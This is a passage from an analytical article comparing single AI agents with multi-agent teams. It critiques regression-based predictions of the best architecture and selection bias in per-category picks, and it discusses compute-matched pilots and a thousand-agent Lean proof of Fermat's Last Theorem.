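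If a test can recognise a correct answer, applying it to several independent attempts can approach pass@n without any communication between agents. If no test exists but the answers are short, a vote is the obvious candidate. For long documents, the options are a hub that writes a synthesis or a reviewer that preferably runs a different model. The coding results suggest that extra agents need something to check their work against. Subagents helped most on the hard tasks when agents could run the original program, but the gain was not concentrated on those tasks when agents had only a written specification.

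### The latency limit and the pilot

The latency limit is easy to apply to a fixed arrangement. If users will wait for at most two calls in a row, the limit rules out a four-stage pipeline and a debate but allows an independent vote, a router or central broadcast. Latency is harder to predict when a lead agent decides during the run how to divide the work. GPT 6 Sol split each application among parallel subagents within minutes. Claude Opus 5.5 usually planned how the parts would fit together, then started builders and testers in successive waves. At maximum effort, Opus 5.5's teams took 2.3 times as long as the single agent.

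The remaining candidates then need a pilot against a vote with the same compute, because teams have often lost their lead in earlier comparisons with such a vote. If the agents are specialists, the pilot should also include a router. Programs and long documents cannot be put to a vote, so the control for them is a single agent with the team's budget. Lyu and colleagues scored unfinished programs every five minutes so that they could compare a single agent and a system with subagents at any given cost. On randomly drawn tasks, subagents added 1 to 5 points at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. At equal cost, the single agent scored at least as high.

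### A formula fitted to 260 configurations

Kim and colleagues tried to predict the best arrangement from properties of the task. They compared one agent with four kinds of team:

- independent agents, whose answers a program joined without a vote or any comparison
- an orchestrator with workers
- a debate that ends in consensus
- a hybrid of orchestrator and debate

The latest version of the study covers five architectures, each tested with nine models on four benchmarks and eight models on two more, for a total of 260 configurations. It does not include shared memory or a staged pipeline.

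| Benchmark | One agent | Independent agents | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance-Agent) | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | about 21% | 31.9% |
| Office tasks (WorkBench) | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% |
| Code repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| Game planning (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |

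Debate scored slightly higher than one agent on office tasks (66.4%) and web research (34.7%). Averaged over all benchmarks and teams, the relative change from adding agents was −0.3%, with a standard deviation of 37.5%.

The predictive model is a regression with 20 coefficients. Its most important terms are

$$\hat P = 0.430 + 0.126\,I + 0.166\,t + 0.250\,P_1 + 0.040\,a - 0.236\,P_1 a - 0.096\,E\,T + \dots$$

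Here $\hat P$ is the predicted success rate, $I$ the model's general capability, $T$ the number of tools, $t$ the logarithm of $1 + T$, $P_1$ the single agent's success rate, and $a$ the logarithm of one plus the number of agents. $E$ is efficiency, or success divided by the number of turns relative to one agent. Each predictor is measured in standard deviations from its average.

On configurations left out of the fit, the full statistical model explains 37.3% of the variance in success rates, while a version with only capability, tools and number of agents explains 36.0%. The full model's figure rises to 41.3% if each language model's average single-agent score on the six benchmarks replaces the general capability index. Kim and colleagues call the full model the best of the four versions tested, but it has the worst AIC, a measure that penalises extra coefficients and is better when lower.

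The regression model correctly predicts the best architecture for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random choice and 54% for a model based only on capability. In these tests, the regression had been fitted to other configurations from the same benchmark. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it has difficulty predicting absolute success rates on a new benchmark, which is the situation someone with a new task faces. For newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, its predictions for teams were off by 6.1 points on average, about twice debate's lead over the single agent there.

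**Diminishing returns.** In the formula, the effect of adding agents is $0.040 - 0.236\,P_1$, which falls to zero when $P_1$ is 0.17 standard deviations above average. Kim and colleagues convert this to a threshold of about 45%, above which more agents tend to hurt. The threshold held for 15 of 16 model-benchmark combinations on the two benchmarks they added last.

They call this their most robust finding, but the coefficient that survives both of their statistical corrections is the 0.250 for $P_1$ itself, which means only that systems in general do better on tasks that one agent does well. The −0.236 coefficient, which produces the diminishing returns, is not significant under either correction. Diminishing returns are still plausible, if only because an agent that succeeds 90% of the time leaves little room for improvement. But debate improved on a single agent that scored 62.9% on office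 tasks, and the orchestrator did worse than one that scored 34.4% on command-line tasks. In the customer-service experiments, the team did worse than the single agent in both cases where this study's rule predicted it would do better. A single-agent score above 45% is a reason to doubt that a team will help, but a pilot is still worth running.

**Overhead with many tools.** Kim and colleagues argue that a team divides its token budget among agents, which leaves each with too little to handle a large set of tools. Their evidence is the coefficient of −0.096 on the interaction between efficiency and number of tools. However, the single agent is the most efficient system, so a negative coefficient means that its predicted advantage shrinks as the number of tools grows, other terms being equal, which is the opposite of their conclusion. They also recommend a debating team for a task with 16 tools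 and a single-agent score of 63%, which contradicts both their argument about tools and the 45% threshold.

Each benchmark has its own number of tools, from 2 to 16, so the regression cannot separate the effect of tools from other differences among the six benchmarks. Similarly, the five coordination measures (efficiency, overhead, message density, redundancy and error amplification) each have one fixed value per architecture, and five architectures are too few to separate their effects. This study does not establish that having many tools hurts performance, but it is reasonable to check for this in a pilot.

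**Errors with and without a central check.** The study's best-known figures are that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and a team with an orchestrator 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from the tokens in the agents' records, how much extra work coordination failures cause, not how many answers are wrong. It is unclear what that means for independent agents, which exchange no messages. The share of failed tasks rose much less, from 53.4% with one agent to 63.0% with independent agents and 53.7% with an orchestrator.

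The breakdown by error type is better evidence for a central check. Agents lost track of earlier information in 24.1% of cases when working independently and 8.3% when working with an orchestrator. Contradictions fell from 16.8% to 9.1%. But the program that joined the independent answers did not take a vote, so the comparison does not show that an orchestrator catches more errors than a vote would.

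**Compute.** Kim and colleagues say they matched total reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per trial, but their efficiency figures do not fit this. One agent and the orchestrator's team succeeded about equally often overall (46.6% and 46.3%), so with equal tokens they should have had about the same success per token. The team's reported success per token is less than a third of the single agent's, which implies that the team used about three times as many tokens. The reported overhead, which ranges from 58% for independent agents to 515% for the hybrid, matches the increase in turns.

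The losses on game planning are convincing because the teams probably had more compute and still did worse. The gain on financial analysis is harder to interpret because independent agents achieved about 20 of the orchestrator's 28 extra points without exchanging messages. Much of the gain may therefore come from more searching rather than from coordination.

### Picking the best arrangement for each category

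Someone with pilot results could skip general rules and simply use whichever arrangement did best on each kind of question. The factory benchmark by Wen and colleagues shows what can go wrong. These are the successes out of 32 questions in each category:

| Category | Best of the four arrangements | Its successes | Debate | Router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Debate | 19 | 19 | 29 |
| Assembly | Central broadcast | 15 | 12 | 14 |
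| Part attributes | Debate | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| Maintenance | Shared memory | 12 | 4 | 7 |
| Fault handling | Staged pipeline | 20 | 16 | 20 |
| **Total of 160** | | **97** | **82** | **101** |

Using the winning arrangement in each category succeeds on 60.6% of the questions, compared with 51.3% for using debate on all of them. But the same results were used both to pick the winners and to score them. An arrangement that got lucky in a category is more likely to be picked for it, and those lucky results then inflate the combined score.

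Suppose all four arrangements were equally good, with a true success rate of 50% in a category. Each would average 16 successes out of 32, with a standard deviation of 2.8, but the best of the four would average about 19. Repeating this calculation with the actual average success rate in each category gives about 13 extra successes over the whole benchmark from luck alone. This estimate would be lower if the arrangements tend to fail on the same questions. The combination had 26 more successes than the average arrangement, so luck could explain about half of its advantage.

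The combination also assumes that every question is categorised correctly. In practice, a router in front of the four arrangements would have to do this, and it would sometimes be wrong. Even with perfect categorisation and hindsight, the combination had four fewer successes than the existing router.

A fair test would fix the choice of arrangement for each category first, then use new questions, preferably about new components. The combination and debate are the same system on general questions and part attributes, so comparing them requires only the other three categories. On those, the combination led by 15 successes out of 96, or about 16 points. If half of that lead is real, and one system succeeds where the other fails on 30% of the questions, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 360 new questions. Running the router and a compute-matched vote on the same questions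 would show whether the combination is worth its extra complexity.

Given the results for each question, an experimenter could get a preliminary answer from the existing data. They would choose the winners using seven of the eight components, score them on the eighth, and repeat until every component had been left out once.

### Fewer subagents, or a thousand agents

Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) recommends merging many routers, planners and specialist subagents into one agent that loads written instructions, called skills, as needed. In comparisons across several companies, such an agent often did better than a team of subagents, frequently at lower cost and latency. KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), a German summary of the article, reports that one customer measured about twice the speed of its earlier multi-agent system.

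These comparisons did not match compute, but where the single agent did better with less compute, matching probably would not have helped the team. But the companies may not be typical. Anthropic describes systems in which every department had built its own subagent, and a well-designed team might have done better. Based on the same advice, the factory benchmark could also include a baseline of one agent with all the specialists' instructions available as skills.

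Anthropic would keep subagents in three situations: when an overfull context measurably lowers performance, when tasks can run in parallel and their contexts aren't needed afterwards, and when a single agent struggles to choose among its tools or has conflicting instructions.

OpenHands, an open-source project for coding agents, has published advice both for and against using teams. In the 2024 post *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems*, Neubig argued that a fixed division of labour fails when an agent needs a tool assigned to another, and that summaries passed between agents lose details. He made exceptions for agents with privileged information and agents acting for different people. He argued from experience and included no compute-matched test. In 2026, OpenHands advised switching to the multi-agent method CAID once a single agent has stalled on a long task, rather than running a single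 agent again with a larger budget. The extended coding runs offer some support for this advice, since the team often overtook the single agent late at equal cost, but they covered only three selected tasks.

At the other extreme, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes two computer-checked proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem. The first, which Anthropic published in September, took dozens of agents and a researcher 11 days and about 6 billion output tokens. The second, in November, took a lead agent and 999 helpers 28.7 hours and a third as many tokens, with no researcher directing them.

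The second team was nine times as fast and used fewer tokens, but this does not show that a larger team is more efficient. It ran a newer model and started with 47 lemmas that the first project had proved, along with a list of 60 statements to prove. An equal-compute test would keep the model, the lemmas and the total tokens the same and change only the number of agents.

A single agent would hardly be a practical control, because it would need about 230 days to produce 2 billion tokens, even writing nonstop at 100 tokens a second. For a task of this size, the main argument for a team is the time it saves.

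The proof also suits a team at every step of the procedure. It is far too large for one context, it splits into statements that agents can prove separately, and the proof language Lean checks each step of the proof. The agents still needed a shared record to coordinate. In the first project, early attempts failed because agents lost track of each other's work, until they moved to a platform that recorded which statements were ready to prove. The thousand agents used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and log finished work.

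Kim and colleagues concluded that under a fixed budget, agents in teams of more than three or four each have too little capacity left for reasoning. The thousand-agent team is consistent with this because its total budget was not limited to that of a single agent, and each member could write about 2 million tokens on average.
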